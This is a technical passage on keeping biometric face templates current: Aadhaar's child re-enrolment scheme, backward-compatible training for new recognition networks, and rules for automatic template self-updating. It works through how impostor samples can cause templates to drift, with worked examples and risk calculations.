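An operator can re-enrol people after failures or on a fixed schedule. If the operator waits for failures, only the people with problems have to come in, but each of them has already had trouble being recognised. An attacker can also fail on purpose and then ask for a new enrolment, so staff must check identity at least as carefully as they did the first time. A fixed schedule suits predictable changes that affect nearly everyone, especially growth.

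### India's schedule for children

India runs a very large re-enrolment scheme of this kind. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues Aadhaar, a twelve-digit identity number that residents use for school admissions, examinations, scholarships and welfare payments. UIDAI's *Aadhaar Enrolment and Update Regulations 2016*, which it has amended many times, require a facial image, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises from everyone who enrols at five or older. Younger children give only a photograph and personal details. UIDAI (2025) says this is because fingerprints and irises "are not mature at that age". The study of children in Potsdam offers little support for that claim about irises, at least from the age of four.

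According to UIDAI's *When Mandatory Biometric Update is to be conducted?*, children give fingerprints, iris scans and a face photograph when they turn five and again when they turn fifteen. UIDAI treats the first update much like a new enrolment, searching its records for duplicates, although the child keeps the same number. The search can reveal that the child already has another number, but it can't confirm that the five-year-old is the baby in the original photograph, because no earlier fingerprints or iris scans exist. Given the results for infants and toddlers, a face matcher can't reliably confirm it either, so the link depends mostly on documents and the parents.

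Under an amendment in force since January 2023, failure to update biometrics within two years of turning five or fifteen is a ground for deactivating a child's Aadhaar number (SCC Online, *Provision on cases requiring deactivation of Aadhaar number modified*, 2022). In its 2025 notice, UIDAI warns only that it may deactivate the number of a child who is past seven and has not updated.

In mid-2025, a child's first Aadhaar biometric update was free until the age of seven and cost ₹100 afterwards. UIDAI (2025) then waived the charge for ages 7 to 15 for one year from October 2025, benefiting nearly 60 million children. According to Jagran Josh's *Children’s Aadhaar Biometric Update Becomes Free*, which cites a November 2026 advisory, the update is now free for ages 5 to 17 until 30 September 2027.

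Even a free and compulsory update leaves many templates out of date, because many families do not come. About 170 million Aadhaar numbers had a mandatory update outstanding in September 2025, according to the Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025). UIDAI then took the service into schools. NDTV Profit's *Attention, Parents, Check Your Child's Aadhaar* reports that the drive reached more than 156,000 schools and completed about 20 million updates in roughly its first year. That is about 12% of the original backlog, although more children turn five or fifteen every day and some families go to ordinary centres. In Uttar Pradesh, about 25 million children were still waiting in October 2026, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Re-enrolment on this scale requires staff to go where the children are.

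UIDAI's ten-year interval also suits some traits better than others. Irises in the Potsdam study still matched with very few rejections after eight and a half years, while children's fingerprint scores and young teenagers' faces were much less stable. A school that relies on irises might manage with the same interval, but one that relies on faces would need a shorter one.

Supervision does not guarantee that a template contains only the right person's biometrics. Under an August 2025 amendment, reprinted by TaxGuru, UIDAI must withdraw an Aadhaar number if it finds that someone else's biometrics were mixed in at enrolment or during an update. The amendment includes no data on how often this happens. A clerk who processes two siblings in a row could plausibly make this mistake, which would store one sibling's sample in the other's template without any attack on the matcher.

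### Replacing the matching model

A newer network may recognise an old photograph that its predecessor could not, as with Grother's pictures of John Lennon. An operator who has kept the enrolment photographs can therefore improve matching without collecting new samples, by running every stored image through the new network and replacing the old embeddings. Engineers call this re-extraction or backfilling.

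The operator cannot skip this step and compare new embeddings with old ones, because training does not fix where each person's embedding lies. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the old network places Mara at (1, 0) and Ines at (0.6, 0.8), and the new network places Mara at (0, 1) and Ines at (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between the sisters is 0.6 in both networks, so both separate them equally well. But Mara's new embedding has a similarity of 0 to her own old one and 0.8 to Ines's old one. The phone would reject Mara against her own template and accept her against her sister's. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and two networks usually differ by more than a rotation like this one.

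Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed training the new network so that its embeddings remain comparable with the old ones. A face network normally learns by sorting training images by person. Its last layer, the classifier, holds a set of weights for each person, and training moves each embedding toward the weights of the right person. Shen and colleagues keep the old network's classifier, freeze it and add a second term to the training loss:

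total loss = loss with the new classifier + λ × loss with the frozen old classifier

The first term makes the new network accurate. The second penalises new embeddings that the old classifier would assign to the wrong person, so each person's new embeddings end up roughly where the old network placed that person. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

For their main test, the researchers trained an old network on half the people in a collection of 1.7 million celebrity photographs and new networks on everyone in it. They compared the networks on the IJB-C face benchmark, measuring verification at a false match rate of 0.01% and search with 1% of searches for people outside the database returning a false match.

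| Embeddings compared | Genuine comparisons accepted | Enrolled people found in search |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New with old, independent training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New with old, backward-compatible training | 80.3–80.6% | 67.2–70.7% |
| New with new, independent training and full re-extraction | 87.0% | 76.9% |

Backward-compatible training kept the old templates usable, but it delivered only part of the improvement that full re-extraction would have given, at most 30% in verification and up to 65% in search. It also made the new network slightly less accurate. When both embeddings came from the new network, it accepted 85.0% to 85.6% of genuine comparisons, against 87.0% when trained without the compatibility constraint.

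Simpler approaches failed, including one in which Shen and colleagues penalised the distance between the old and new embeddings of each training image. The resulting network accepted only 3.1% of genuine comparisons with old templates. Their own method also failed in two tests. In one, the old network had used a different type of training loss, and comparisons between new and old embeddings reached 67.1%, compared with 73.3% for the old network alone, so the upgrade would have made recognition worse. In the other, a change to the new network's last step allowed only non-negative numbers in the embedding, and acceptance dropped to 34.7%.

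Compatibility can carry over several versions. A third network, trained for compatibility only with the second, still worked with templates from the first. It accepted 54.0% of genuine comparisons, against 41.5% for the first network alone. But the second network had accepted 56.3% with the same templates, so moving from the second to the third did not help people with the oldest templates. An operator who relies on compatibility for many years should expect to re-extract or re-enrol eventually.

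Later work tries to reduce the loss of accuracy that compatibility can cause. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) addresses the problem that an old network may barely separate some people, and a new one trained to match it will have the same weakness. Its method shifts the old reference points apart during training, so the new network has more freedom where the old one was weak. *CoReS* (2021) instead keeps the arrangement of the embeddings stationary from version to version, so that each new network is compatible with all earlier ones. *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026) returns to this idea.

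Another approach trains the new network without forcing its embeddings to match the old ones, and translates between the two sets. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) translates the new sample. The updated model computes a score for each of its classes, a matrix reduces these scores to the form used in the older database, and the system compares the result with the stored features. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) also tests partial re-extraction, in which the new model processes a chosen share of the database first while the rest stays in the old form. Its tests use general image collections, including bird pictures. The operator of a face system would still have to measure the FMR of mixed comparisons separately, because a threshold that suits two new embeddings may be too loose or too strict for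 a new embedding and an old one.

All this effort would be unnecessary if every operator kept the original images, but keeping them creates a privacy risk. A photograph can be used in any face recognition system, including those the person never agreed to. It also shows the person's approximate age and sometimes an illness, and a thief can print it and hold it up to a camera. An embedding is less useful to a thief, although attackers can sometimes reconstruct a recognisable face from it. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* lists working without access to users' images as an advantage of template updating over retraining a network, which requires them. An operator who wants to keep re-extraction possible can encrypt the images, store them apart from the live system and decrypt them only for a model change.

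Without stored images, the operator can still migrate people one at a time. At Mara's next unlock, the old network checks her face against the old template, and the new network computes an embedding of the same image and starts a new template with it. This is convenient, but it is the riskiest kind of self-update because a single accepted sample becomes the whole new template. If Ines is the first to unlock the phone after the upgrade, the new template will represent only her face. Requiring a passcode at that moment would keep strangers out, but not Ines. The operator must also keep the old network in service for months for people who rarely log in.

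### Automatic updating on daily photographs

Orrù's thesis is the most direct test of automatic updating for faces over several years. She built a dataset called APhotoEveryday (APE) from YouTube videos by people who had photographed themselves every day. It covers 98 people, with an average of 825 images over 4.1 years each, and the longest series runs for sixteen years. The other datasets she lists for adaptive face recognition either cover at most two years or have no documented time span.

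She first tested fixed templates, each containing a person's first five images. For each later image, the system used the 2015 network FaceNet to find the nearest template among those of everyone in the dataset. The table gives the share of images it identified correctly, and the longest runs of successes and failures as average shares of a person's images.

| Time span of the person's images | Correct | Longest run correct | Longest run wrong |
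|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 92.1% | 47.7% | 0.8% |
| Two to five years | 93.6% | 37.5% | 0.8% |
| Over five years | 82.3% | 28.9% | 1.7% |

Accuracy held up for five years and was about ten points lower beyond that. Orrù concludes that templates lose their value over very long periods and need replacing, but the runs of failures suggest a more complicated explanation. In the group with the longest spans, almost 18% of images failed, yet the longest run of failures averaged only 1.7% of a person's images. If people had outgrown their templates, the failures should have come in long stretches toward the end. Scattered failures look more like the result of bad light, an odd expression or new glasses, and a second attempt might have fixed many of them. The three groups also consist of different people, and some of the videos show teenagers growing up, so the drop is not purely an effect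 of time.

For the comparison with updating, Orrù divided each person's later images into nine batches in order of time. The system updated its templates with one batch and was then tested on the next. She set the update threshold to accept 1% of impostor comparisons, which is loose when there are many impostors. A batch holds about 91 images per person, so if a template were compared with every image of the other 97 people, the system would accept about 88 of some 8,800 impostor images, nearly as many as the genuine images available.

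The result depended on what the system did with the samples it accepted. Ordinary self-update, which keeps all of them, did worse than the best selection methods. In all three groups, K-means, which keeps only the few samples nearest the centre of those attributed to the user, gave a lower EER than not updating. With FaceNet, the K-means EER also stayed level from batch to batch, while the error of the unchanged templates rose.

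Orrù shows these error rates as curves. *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, an earlier test on the first 46 people in the dataset, gives averages:

| Features | No update | Ordinary self-update | K-means selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, 128 numbers | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| BSIF, a method without a neural network | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

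With the better FaceNet model, K-means selection cut the EER by three quarters. Ordinary self-update was worse than no update for all three kinds of features, although the difference was small compared with the variation between batches. The researchers think impostor samples are the probable cause, since their share of the templates kept rising under ordinary self-update. Both works show these shares only in plots, without exact values. Orrù says the best selection methods let in very few impostors. For the three people whose stored images she shows, K-means had let in none.

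Both works also claim that updating with selection does better than a human supervisor, but this claim is weak. To simulate the supervisor, the researchers picked samples at random from those that the matcher had already attributed to the user, including some from impostors. A clerk who re-enrols somebody, by contrast, looks at the person and checks a document. The experiments therefore compare K-means with random selection and do not show whether K-means can do as well as re-enrolment.

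The thesis also used old networks: FaceNet, plus ResNet50 and SeNet50, whose designs date from 2015 and 2017. NIST's results since then suggest that a current matcher would lose less accuracy over five years, at least for adults, so an update would have less to restore. The risk from impostors may also be smaller, because a network that separates people better lets fewer impostors past the threshold. There is no reliable estimate of either effect yet.

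Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, tested automatic updating with ArcFace, a somewhat newer network. Their system always keeps the original frontal image and adds up to 30 later embeddings that differ enough from those already stored. On IJB-C, at an FMR of 0.1%, the share of genuine comparisons it accepted rose from 82.3% to 91.7%. But the test covered pose rather than ageing, and the researchers simulated head turns by altering embeddings. They do not report how many impostor samples entered the templates. Some of the figures are also hard to explain. At a head turn of 30 degrees, accuracy with updating rose from 83.2% to 91.2% when they added noise. At 45 degrees, the paper gives the starting accuracy as 71.2% in one place and 59% in another.

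Even if the improvement is real, much of it seems to come simply from having side views in the template. An operator could capture those under supervision by asking people to turn their heads at enrolment.

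## Choosing the rule by which new samples enter the template

An operator who chooses automatic updating needs a rule for which samples to store. Most published rules are variations on self-update. They differ in how strictly a new sample is judged, what it is compared with, and how long it is kept.

### The basic algorithm

Orrù, Marcialis and Roli (2019), in *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition*, write out the traditional version, which works on batches of samples:

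1. Estimate the update threshold from the templates collected at enrolment.
2. Measure the distance from each new sample to the stored ones and find the nearest.
3. If that distance is below the threshold, label the sample with the name of the nearest template's owner and add it to that person's template. Otherwise, discard it.
4. After the batch, estimate the threshold again from the enlarged templates and continue with the next batch.

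Researchers call the label in step 3 a pseudo-label because nobody has confirmed it. Some versions keep the original threshold and skip the new estimate in step 4.

Suppose the door of Mara's office has a crude matcher that reduces each face to a single number. Mara enrolled with samples at 10 and 12, and her colleague Tom with samples at 21 and 24. Their closest samples are 9 apart. The operator sets the update threshold to half of that, 4.5, so that no new sample can be within the threshold of both people's samples. Four samples then arrive, one at a time, all with Mara's badge.

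| New sample | Nearest stored sample | Distance | Fixed threshold (4.5) | Threshold re-estimated after each stored sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 2 | Stored | Stored; threshold falls to 3.5 |
| 13 | 12 or 14 | 1 | Stored | Stored |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | Discarded | Discarded |
| 18 | 14 | 4 | Stored | Discarded |

With the fixed threshold, Mara's template ends up with 10, 12, 13, 14 and 18. The sample at 18 is closer to Tom's 21 than to any of Mara's other samples, so it may well be Tom using a borrowed badge. Once 18 is stored, Tom's enrolment sample is only 3 away from the template and would qualify for storage too. Re-estimation keeps 18 out here, because the gap between Mara and Tom has shrunk to 7 by the time it arrives. But if the sample really was Mara's, the system has missed an update. Re-estimation can also go wrong once its data include impostor samples.

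The order of arrival also matters. If 18 had come first, its nearest neighbour would have been 12, at a distance of 6, and both versions would have discarded it. Rattani, Freni and colleagues note this dependence in systems that update after every sample (*Template Update Methods in Adaptive Biometric Systems*, 2009).

### Thresholds and timing

If the same threshold controls both access and storage, as on the household phone, the template adapts quickly, but every false match adds an impostor's sample to it. Most self-update systems in the literature therefore use a second, stricter threshold for storage.

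A common strict choice is the zeroFAR threshold, at which no impostor comparison in the operator's data passes. It is certain to exclude impostors only in the comparisons used to set it, though Orrù and colleagues write that it assures that the system takes no impostor for a genuine user. An operator who has made 3,000 independent impostor comparisons without a false match can be 95% confident only that the true FMR is below about 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 impostor attempts would put about ten wrong samples into templates.

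Rattani and colleagues observe that strict thresholds also cause missed updates, since they admit only samples very close to the enrolled ones. The first templates therefore determine what the system can later add, which makes a good enrolment even more important with automatic updating.

There is no standard way to set the two thresholds. Giot and colleagues chose theirs by trial for typing rhythm, and warn that the best values may be hard to find in a live system. They suggest deriving the access threshold from all users' enrolment samples and the update threshold from the access threshold. In their data, half the threshold that gave the EER in the first session worked about as well as their hand-picked value. Matchers use different scales, so an operator can't simply copy the factor of one half.

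The other basic choice is when to update the template. A system that updates immediately adapts from one login to the next without storing samples for later. Updating in batches requires the system to keep samples until the batch is complete, which uses memory and creates a privacy risk, but lets it compare them with one another before accepting any.

Batches can also slow adaptation. In the basic algorithm, the system compares every sample in a batch with the template as it was before the batch. If 14 and 18 had arrived in the same batch, the system would have discarded 18 because it was 6 away from the nearest stored sample. A template can therefore move by at most one threshold's width per batch, which is plenty for an adult's face updated monthly but may be too little for a new typing habit. Rattani and colleagues cite one comparison of immediate and batch updating that found no significant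 difference in performance.

### Windows, averages and weights

A growing store keeps every sample that passes the update threshold. A sliding window holds a fixed number and drops the oldest when a new one comes in. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so a window of six embeddings for each of 1,000 employees takes 12 megabytes. If each employee adds 50 samples a month, a growing store reaches about 6 gigabytes after five years. A server can hold that, but each login requires about 3,000 comparisons instead of six, and a smart card has no room for that many embeddings.

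A growing store also keeps every impostor sample it accepts. Giot and colleagues compared nine update methods in a typing experiment. The sliding window stored the second-smallest share of impostor samples, after the system that never updated, and the growing store ranked seventh. The growing store did better on missed genuine samples, ranking third to the sliding window's eighth.

A window of a fixed number of samples covers very different periods for different people. If Mara unlocks her phone 50 times a day, a window of ten covers a few waking hours, and one evening in a dark restaurant could replace her whole template. Someone who logs in once a month would need most of a year to replace ten samples. The window size also affects how fast an attacker can take over the template. Some systems drop the least frequently used sample instead of the oldest. This protects a good enrolment sample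 that still matches every day, but it would also protect a sample from Ines if she used the phone a lot.

How the matcher compares a new sample with several stored ones affects how well it can follow a change in the trait. Suppose the trait moves steadily by one unit from each sample to the next, and the system has stored every sample so far.

| What the matcher compares with | Distance to the next sample |
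|---|---|
| The nearest stored sample | 1 |
| The average distance to the last 10 samples | 5.5 |
| A running average in which each new sample has a weight of 10% | 10 |
| The average distance to a growing store of 100 samples | 50.5 |

With an update threshold of 20, the first three rules can follow this change indefinitely, but the growing store with averaging can't. For n stored samples, the average distance is (n + 1) / 2, which reaches 20 when n = 39. The system then discards the next sample, and later ones are even further away, so the template never updates again.

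Matching against the nearest sample follows change best, but it also makes a single wrongly added sample most harmful. On the household phone, which averages over ten embeddings, one stored embedding of Ines raised her ordinary score only to 0.58. If the phone had used the highest of the ten similarities instead, her score would have risen to 0.85.

A running average needs the least storage, because it merges each new sample into a single template:

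new template = (1 − α) × old template + α × new sample

The weight α determines how quickly older samples lose influence. After n further updates, a sample has a weight of α(1 − α)ⁿ, so with α = 0.1 its influence halves every six or seven updates. Equal weights suit changes that come and go, such as glasses or lighting. Giving recent samples more weight suits growth and ageing, which go in one direction. Rattani and colleagues call a merged template of this kind a "super template" and report that most systems that update immediately have used one. An operator who later discovers a bad sample can't remove it unless the system has recorded each update.

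### Keeping an old template beside a new one

Suppose Tom grows a beard over six weeks, and the office door uses a sliding window of ten samples. As new samples replace old ones, the window soon contains no picture of his bare chin. When he shaves, the door may reject him, although his enrolment template would have matched if it had been left unchanged.

Giot and colleagues propose keeping two sub-templates for each person and handling them differently. One might stay as it was at enrolment while the other is updated from a sliding window of recent samples. The system compares a new sample with both and either averages the two distances or takes the smaller one. Taking the smaller one would work better for someone with two different looks, who would then need to match only one of them, but it also gives an impostor two chances to match.

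The researchers ranked the nine methods on five measures of error and added up the ranks. The average of a sliding and a growing sub-template came first with 17 points. Two of the other printed totals don't match the ranks in the same table. The plain sliding window should have 20 points instead of 23, and the method that takes the smaller distance to the same two sub-templates should have 21 instead of 18. These corrections move the sliding window into second place, a modest three points behind the winner. Adding ranks also gives storing an impostor's sample the same weight as missing an update, though someone responsible for a secure door would probably consider it worse.

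### Storing only some of the accepted samples

Most samples from daily use are nearly identical to ones already in the template, so storing them takes up memory without improving recognition. After a sample passes the update threshold, the context-sensitive rule described in Orrù's thesis compares its lighting with that of the stored images and keeps it only if the lighting is new. This slows the growth of the store but doesn't cap its size. Unusual lighting also makes a match less certain, as on the evening when the matcher let Ines in because of poor light, so the rule tends to keep samples whose labels are more doubtful.

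Orrù and colleagues take the opposite approach and keep a fixed number of typical samples. They assume that each person's samples cluster around one centre and that the samples far from it are the ones that overlap with other people. They test three ways of choosing:

- K-means sorts the samples of all enrolled people into as many clusters as there are people, assigns each cluster to the person with the most samples in it, and keeps the samples nearest its centre.
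- MDIST keeps the set of a person's samples that lie closest to one another.
- DEND keeps the samples that lie furthest apart.

At the office door, the fixed threshold had assigned samples 10, 12, 13, 14 and 18 to Mara. K-means with two clusters groups 18 with Tom's 21 and 24. Mara's cluster is then centred at 12.25, so a three-sample template keeps the closest samples, 12, 13 and 14. MDIST keeps the same three, while DEND keeps 10, 12 and the doubtful 18.

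The experimental results are consistent with this. The researchers used three face datasets, the largest with 187 people, and four kinds of features. With K-means and MDIST, the share of impostor samples in the templates stayed close to zero, and the EER never rose above that of a system without updating. DEND let in many impostors. Storing five, six or seven samples per template made little difference. But the researchers divided each person's images into batches at random, which mixed early and late pictures. The tests therefore show that K-means and MDIST keep impostors out, but not that they can follow a face as it ages. The evidence on ageing comes from the daily photographs, which Orrù processed in chronological order.

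The assumption that a person's samples have a single centre fails for someone who wears glasses half the time and whose samples form two clusters. Keeping only one cluster would discard half of that person's normal appearance. Orrù and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest either choosing the more representative cluster or keeping both. K-means also needs samples from several people. On a phone with one enrolled user there is only one cluster, so the method keeps the samples nearest the overall average. If Ines uses the phone more than Mara, that average will move toward Ines. MDIST has the same weakness when most of the accepted samples come from one impostor.

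### Labelling samples with a graph

Self-update compares each new sample only with the template. A graph-based rule also considers how the new samples resemble one another. It represents every sample as a node and links similar samples, with a larger weight w for a closer match. Known genuine samples have the value 1 and known impostor samples the value 0. Every unlabelled sample x then receives the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

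f(x) = Σ w(x, y) f(y) / Σ w(x, y)

A function with this property is called harmonic, and f(x) serves as an estimate of the probability that x is genuine.

Suppose a new sample, A, is linked to Mara's template with a weight of 0.8, and a second new sample, B, is linked to A with the same weight. B has no direct link to the template, but it is linked to a known impostor with a weight of 0.2. Solving the two equations gives f(A) = 0.83 and f(B) = 0.67. Ordinary self-update would have discarded B because it looks too different from the template. The graph rule classifies B as genuine because A links it to the template.

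Rattani, Marcialis and colleagues (2012), in *A dual-staged classification-selection approach for automated update of biometric templates*, combine this labelling with a second stage that selects the most informative samples. According to Orrù's description of the method, the samples with a value above 0.5 become candidates, and the system computes the remaining risk of wrong labels:

risk = Σ min(f(x), 1 − f(x))

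In the example, the risk is 0.17 + 0.33 = 0.50. If the system stores A and sets its value to 1, f(B) rises to 0.80 and the risk falls to 0.20. If it stores B instead, f(A) rises to 1 and the risk falls to zero. The rule therefore stores B first. B differs more from the template than A does, so storing it is useful if B is Mara with a new haircut. But the calculation assumes a sample's label is correct once the sample is stored, so it would give the same result if B were Ines.

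On fingerprints, the graph-based method reduced errors by 67% compared with a system that never updated. According to Giot (2013), the data came from nine sessions, and 33% of the incoming samples were from impostors. The method did better than self-update because it stored more samples. It also did better than supervised updating, which Giot attributes to its storing fewer wrong or uninformative samples. A later comparison, *Biometric system adaptation by self-update and graph-based techniques* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2013), also favoured the graph-based method over self-update.

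Both studies used data that the University of Cagliari had collected for research on updating, and most of the researchers worked there. In the face experiments by Orrù and colleagues, from the same university, risk minimisation did worse than K-means and MDIST. Risk minimisation also needs known impostor samples and enough new samples to build a graph, so it is better suited to a server that updates overnight than to a phone.

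### Why self-update should work

Several experiments have found that self-update improves recognition. This seems surprising when the update threshold is strict, because a system that stores only samples closely resembling the template should learn almost nothing. In *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?*, Marcialis, Didaci and colleagues (2012) sought to explain the improvement for the zeroFAR threshold and tested their explanation on a public dataset designed for research on adaptive systems.

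Roli (2014), in *Analysis of unsupervised template update in biometric recognition systems*, explains the process as path-based clustering. Two samples belong to the same cluster if a chain of other samples connects them without any large gap, even if the two ends are far apart. The path distance between samples x and y is the largest single step on the best available chain:

path distance(x, y) = the minimum, over all chains from x to y, of the largest step

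Mara's samples at 10 and 14 are 4 apart, but the chain 10, 12, 13, 14 has no step larger than 2. A system with an update threshold of 2.5 would reject 14 if it arrived straight after enrolment at 10, but would accept it once 12 and 13 had joined the template. A strict threshold thus limits each step, but the total distance can still become large.

The argument holds only if the genuine user supplies samples often enough that no gap in the chain exceeds the threshold, and in an order that lets the system use them. The template must also retain the samples that form the latest link, and the matcher must compare new samples with the nearest stored sample, or with an average that doesn't fall too far behind.

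The most important condition for security is that no impostor comes within the threshold of any sample on the chain. Setting a zeroFAR threshold at enrolment checks this only for the starting sample. At the office door, a threshold of 4.5 distinguished the two colleagues on the first day, but the chain 14, 18, 21 leads from Mara to Tom in steps of 4 and 3, both within the threshold. With a good modern matcher, the gaps between most people are large compared with the variation in one person's samples, but the gaps between close relatives may not be.

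The supporting evidence covers fairly short periods. *Self adaptive systems* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2011) reports that self-update made a matcher more robust over time, and the Cagliari dataset used in much of this work spans a year and a half. Ordinary self-update did poorly on the daily photographs, but that experiment used an update threshold far looser than zeroFAR, so it doesn't refute the theory. The result suggests that the chains come to include other people's samples when the threshold is loose.

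### Slow ageing and sudden injury

Slow ageing meets the conditions well. At the median rate that Ganmati and colleagues measured for 64-bit face templates, ageing would change a daily user's template by about 0.0004 bits between samples, and a yearly user's by only 0.14 bits. Differences in light, pose and expression between two ordinary samples are much larger. If the update threshold is loose enough to store a fair share of ordinary samples, ageing alone will not stop the template from updating. For an adult, one good sample every few months could be enough. A small child's face changes more between samples, and long school holidays could leave a gap.

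An injury breaks the chain at once. Suppose Mara has a cycling accident and her swollen face gives samples around −5. Her nearest stored sample is at 10, so the distance is 15, while the threshold is 4.5 for updates and, say, 7 for access. The door rejects her and stores nothing, so repeated attempts will fail in the same way without changing the template. Raising the update threshold to 16 would let her new face in, but it would also let in both of Tom's enrolment samples, which are 7 and 10 away from her sample at 14.

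If her face heals back to about 8, its distance from the template is 2 and updating resumes. If it settles at 4, the distance is 6, so the door opens every morning but the system never stores the new face. Mara and the operator notice nothing wrong, but she is now much closer to the access threshold, and slightly poor light may lock her out.

Real data contain such breaks. Rattani, Marcialis and Roli (2011), in *Temporal Analysis of Biometric Template Update Procedures in Uncontrolled Environment*, compared update methods on samples collected over a year and a half. According to Giot and colleagues, the study covered the faces and fingerprints of 40 people, and some people's samples formed unconnected groups. Self-update can't get from one group to another, however long it runs. Orrù likewise describes the changes in her long series of daily photographs as random rather than gradual.

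A graph-based rule also fails here if no sample lies between the old face and the new one. Two sub-templates don't help either, because both represent the face before the accident. The system needs evidence from outside the face matcher, such as a passcode or a second biometric trait, or a clerk has to re-enrol Mara.

The table compares the rules, assuming each has a strict update threshold. None of them lets the matcher learn an abrupt change without outside evidence.

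| Rule | Storage | Speed of adaptation | Exposure to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | Fixed | None | No impostor updates, but every update is missed |
| Growing store, nearest sample | Grows without limit | Fast | High; one impostor sample is enough and stays for good |
| Growing store, average | Grows without limit | Slower with every sample, and may stop | Each impostor sample counts for little but stays; many missed updates later |
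| Sliding window | Fixed | Fast for frequent users | Impostor samples leave in time unless new ones replace them; forgets earlier looks |
| Running average | One template | Depends on α | Errors fade but are hard to remove |
| Two sub-templates | Two stores, fixed or growing | Fast if one is a sliding window | Moderate with averaging, higher if either one is enough to match |
| New capture conditions only | Grows slowly | Only when conditions change | Favours samples with doubtful labels |
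| Graph with risk minimisation | Grows batch by batch | Can take several steps in one batch | One wrong link can bring in several impostor samples |
| K-means or MDIST | Fixed | One step per batch | Low while most accepted samples are genuine; drops rare but genuine looks |
| DEND | Fixed | One step per batch, toward unusual samples | High |

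## How a template drifts toward an impostor without an attack

A template can come to describe the wrong person without anyone intending harm. If someone picks up a relative's phone and the matcher makes a rare false match, the update rule stores that person's sample. How far the template then drifts depends on how much the sample helps the same person match at the next attempt, and on how soon the owner's samples replace it.

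### From one false match to a shared template

In the earlier example, Mara's phone unlocks at an average similarity of 0.60 to its ten stored embeddings. Those of her sister Ines have a similarity of 0.55 to Mara's and 0.85 to one another, and Mara's have 0.80 to one another. If k of the ten stored embeddings come from Ines, the sisters' ordinary scores are:

Ines: 0.55 + 0.03k

Mara: 0.80 − 0.025k

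Light, angle and expression push individual scores above or below these values. Suppose this variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0162. Ines then has a one in a thousand chance against a clean template.

| Ines's embeddings in the template | Ines's ordinary score | Chance that Ines unlocks the phone | Mara's ordinary score | Chance that Mara unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
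| 0 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.80 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 11% | 0.775 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 73% | 0.75 | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 99% | 0.725 | Nearly 100% |
| 7 | 0.76 | Nearly 100% | 0.625 | 94% |
| 8 | 0.79 | Nearly 100% | 0.60 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.82 | Nearly 100% | 0.575 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.85 | Nearly 100% | 0.55 | 0.1% |

Once the template contains one sample from Ines, she is about a hundred times more likely to get in. With three to seven of her embeddings in the template, the phone opens for both sisters and neither notices a problem. With nine, it rejects Mara most of the time, so few of her new samples can enter the template and correct it. Giot and colleagues describe the same process for typing rhythm, where a template that has taken in impostor samples drifts away from its owner's typing and accepts more impostors.

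Genuine samples can also move a template toward other people before it contains any of those people's samples. According to Orrù and colleagues, the first faces a self-update system adds look much like those from enrolment, with small differences in lighting. After several rounds of updating, it adds faces with stronger expressions or in more unusual conditions, where different people look more alike, and impostors' samples start to enter.

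### How the owner's samples push the impostor out

In the table k is fixed, but on a phone that drops the oldest embedding whenever it stores a new one, k changes throughout the day. If Mara unlocks the phone 50 times a day and Ines tries once, Mara's next ten samples will push out Ines's within a few hours. When Ines tries again the next day, the template no longer contains her sample, and her chance of a match is back to one in a thousand. The risk is greatest right after the false match, when a second try within minutes would have an 11% chance of succeeding.

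If the sisters share the phone more evenly, the mix of embeddings in the template reflects their recent use. Ines needs about three embeddings in the template to get in reliably, so she can keep her access with roughly 30% of the unlocks. If Mara then leaves the phone at home for a weekend and Ines unlocks it ten times in a row, none of Mara's embeddings remain.

A single mistake has far less effect on a growing store that averages all similarities. When the store holds 500 samples, adding one embedding of Ines raises her score by only 0.0006.

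### One attempt a day for a year

How likely is the first mistake? Suppose a relative tries the phone once a day for a year, and the phone stores every sample it accepts. If each attempt succeeds with a probability equal to the FMR, independently of the others, the chance of at least one impostor update in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − FMR)ⁿ

| FMR | Chance of an impostor update within 365 attempts | Average wait for the first one |
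|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2,700 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 27 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 100 days |

A 0.04% yearly chance is negligible for one family, but a manufacturer with ten million phones in such households should expect impostor updates on about 3,650 of them every year. If the phone has a stricter threshold for updates than for access, the estimate should use the false match rate (FMR) at the update threshold.

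The formula depends heavily on the independence assumption. A published FMR is an average over many pairs of people, and very different populations can have the same average. An FMR of one in a thousand could mean that every pair matches once in a thousand attempts, or that one pair in a thousand matches every time and the rest never do. In the second case, 0.1% of households would have an impostor update on the first day, and the rest would have none all year. For a randomly chosen stranger, the formula therefore gives an upper limit, provided the average FMR is right.

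A sister is much more likely than a stranger to match falsely, so the published FMR usually understates her chance at each attempt. Her attempts also resemble one another, because her face stays the same and she often holds the phone under the same lamp, so a false match one day may well recur the next. Once the matcher stores the first sample, the formula no longer applies, because her chance then depends on what the template contains.

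### Siblings and twins

No general factor converts an FMR for strangers into one for siblings, because the factor varies with the matcher and the family. Two sisters a year apart may look more alike than a brother and sister ten years apart. The risk of contamination depends heavily on this factor. If the FMR for strangers is one in a million, the formula gives a sister whose rate is 100 times higher a 3.6% chance of contaminating the template within a year. If her rate is 1,000 times higher, the chance is 31%.

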